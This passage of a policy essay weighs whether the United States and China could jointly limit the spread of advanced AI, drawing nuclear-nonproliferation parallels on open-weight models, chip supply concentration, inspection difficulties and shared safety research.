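A company or group that uses open weights has no good counterpart in the nuclear record. The private firms that sold Pakistan parts for enrichment come closest, but Pakistan still had to build a plant. A group that downloads a model can skip training, the most expensive step. Barnett notes that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

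Such a group does not have to wait long for a good model either. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In October it put the lag in cyber skills at six to seven months. The true gap may be wider, since *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. But even doubling the four-month estimate gives a lag of only eight months, which is short compared with the years Johnson expected an attack to gain. Epoch also found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best available models within a year or less.

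Nobody can take back a model once it is published, so the two governments would have to act beforehand, mostly by restraining companies in their own countries. This is a little like the 1960s, when Washington restrained West Germany and Moscow kept the bomb from its own allies. It has the same weakness, because if only one government stopped its companies from publishing, it would lose foreign users to the other country's companies.

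### The case that AI is easier to control

The best argument for joint control is that few companies supply AI hardware, whereas China could mine its own uranium. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Barnett adds that only a handful of suppliers make the advanced memory these chips need and the machines that print their circuits.

Epoch AI estimates that China's Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A separate Epoch analysis calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory in 2028 as China could make, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Most third countries have far less money and far fewer engineers than China, so they would presumably do worse.

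The United States and China also hold more than 80 percent of the world's AI compute, so they have fewer governments to persuade than the superpowers had. They can also act by withholding chips from a country instead of bombing it. If they later found that they had misjudged its program, they could resume sales, whereas an air raid on Baotou would have been an irreversible mistake.

The main objection is that controls on new chips do nothing about the millions already sold. Barnett accepts that existing chips are much harder to track than new ones, and thinks that their spread may be irreversible once it is wide enough. China would also be joining a system that the United States and its partners control. The most important chip factories are in Taiwan, so a war over the island would threaten supply. Barnett says that any war between the two powers would also make even basic diplomacy impossible.

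These objections are strongest against a limit meant to last for decades. Over a few years, the small number of suppliers gives an advantage that Washington and Moscow lacked against China in 1963.

### The case that AI is harder to control

The first argument against joint control is that AI models can be copied. Inspectors can watch a country take apart a bomb, but when a developer deletes a dangerous model, nobody can prove that no copy remains. Barnett calls this an unsolved problem and notes that ordinary training already spreads many copies across many chips. He concludes that governments need to act before anyone trains such a model. That is reasonable, but governments would have to recognize the danger in advance, and Barnett himself says that nobody knows before training what abilities a model will have.

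AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. *The Path to AI Arms Control* points out that private companies drive AI's development, whereas governments built the bomb. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of performance on standard tests falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. As more businesses come to depend on AI, a government that restricts it will face more opposition at home.

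Supporters of a limit can reply that nuclear reactors also had civilian uses, and the NPT dealt with this through inspection. Barnett's plan would likewise let people keep using existing models. But nuclear inspectors can check for missing uranium or plutonium by weighing it, while AI inspectors would have to tell whether a chip was training a new model or only running an old one. Barnett says the tools for this are still little more than prototypes.

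The hardest problem is that the United States and China, which would have to enforce the limits together, worry most about each other. The United States and the Soviet Union did too, and they still agreed on the NPT. But by the late 1960s each could already destroy the other, and keeping the bomb from West Germany did not change that. The United States and China do not yet know which of them will gain more from AI, or how much more. Either might refuse a limit on third parties if it led to inspections of its own laboratories, or if it meant losing the help of a friendly country in the race.

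*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that joint research on safety is more promising and might succeed even if other efforts fail. Every country gains if its rivals can control their own AI, so each has a reason to share methods that work. The United States had a similar reason during the Cold War to share information about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Shared safety methods could make American and Chinese AI less dangerous, but they would not stop anyone else from acquiring AI.
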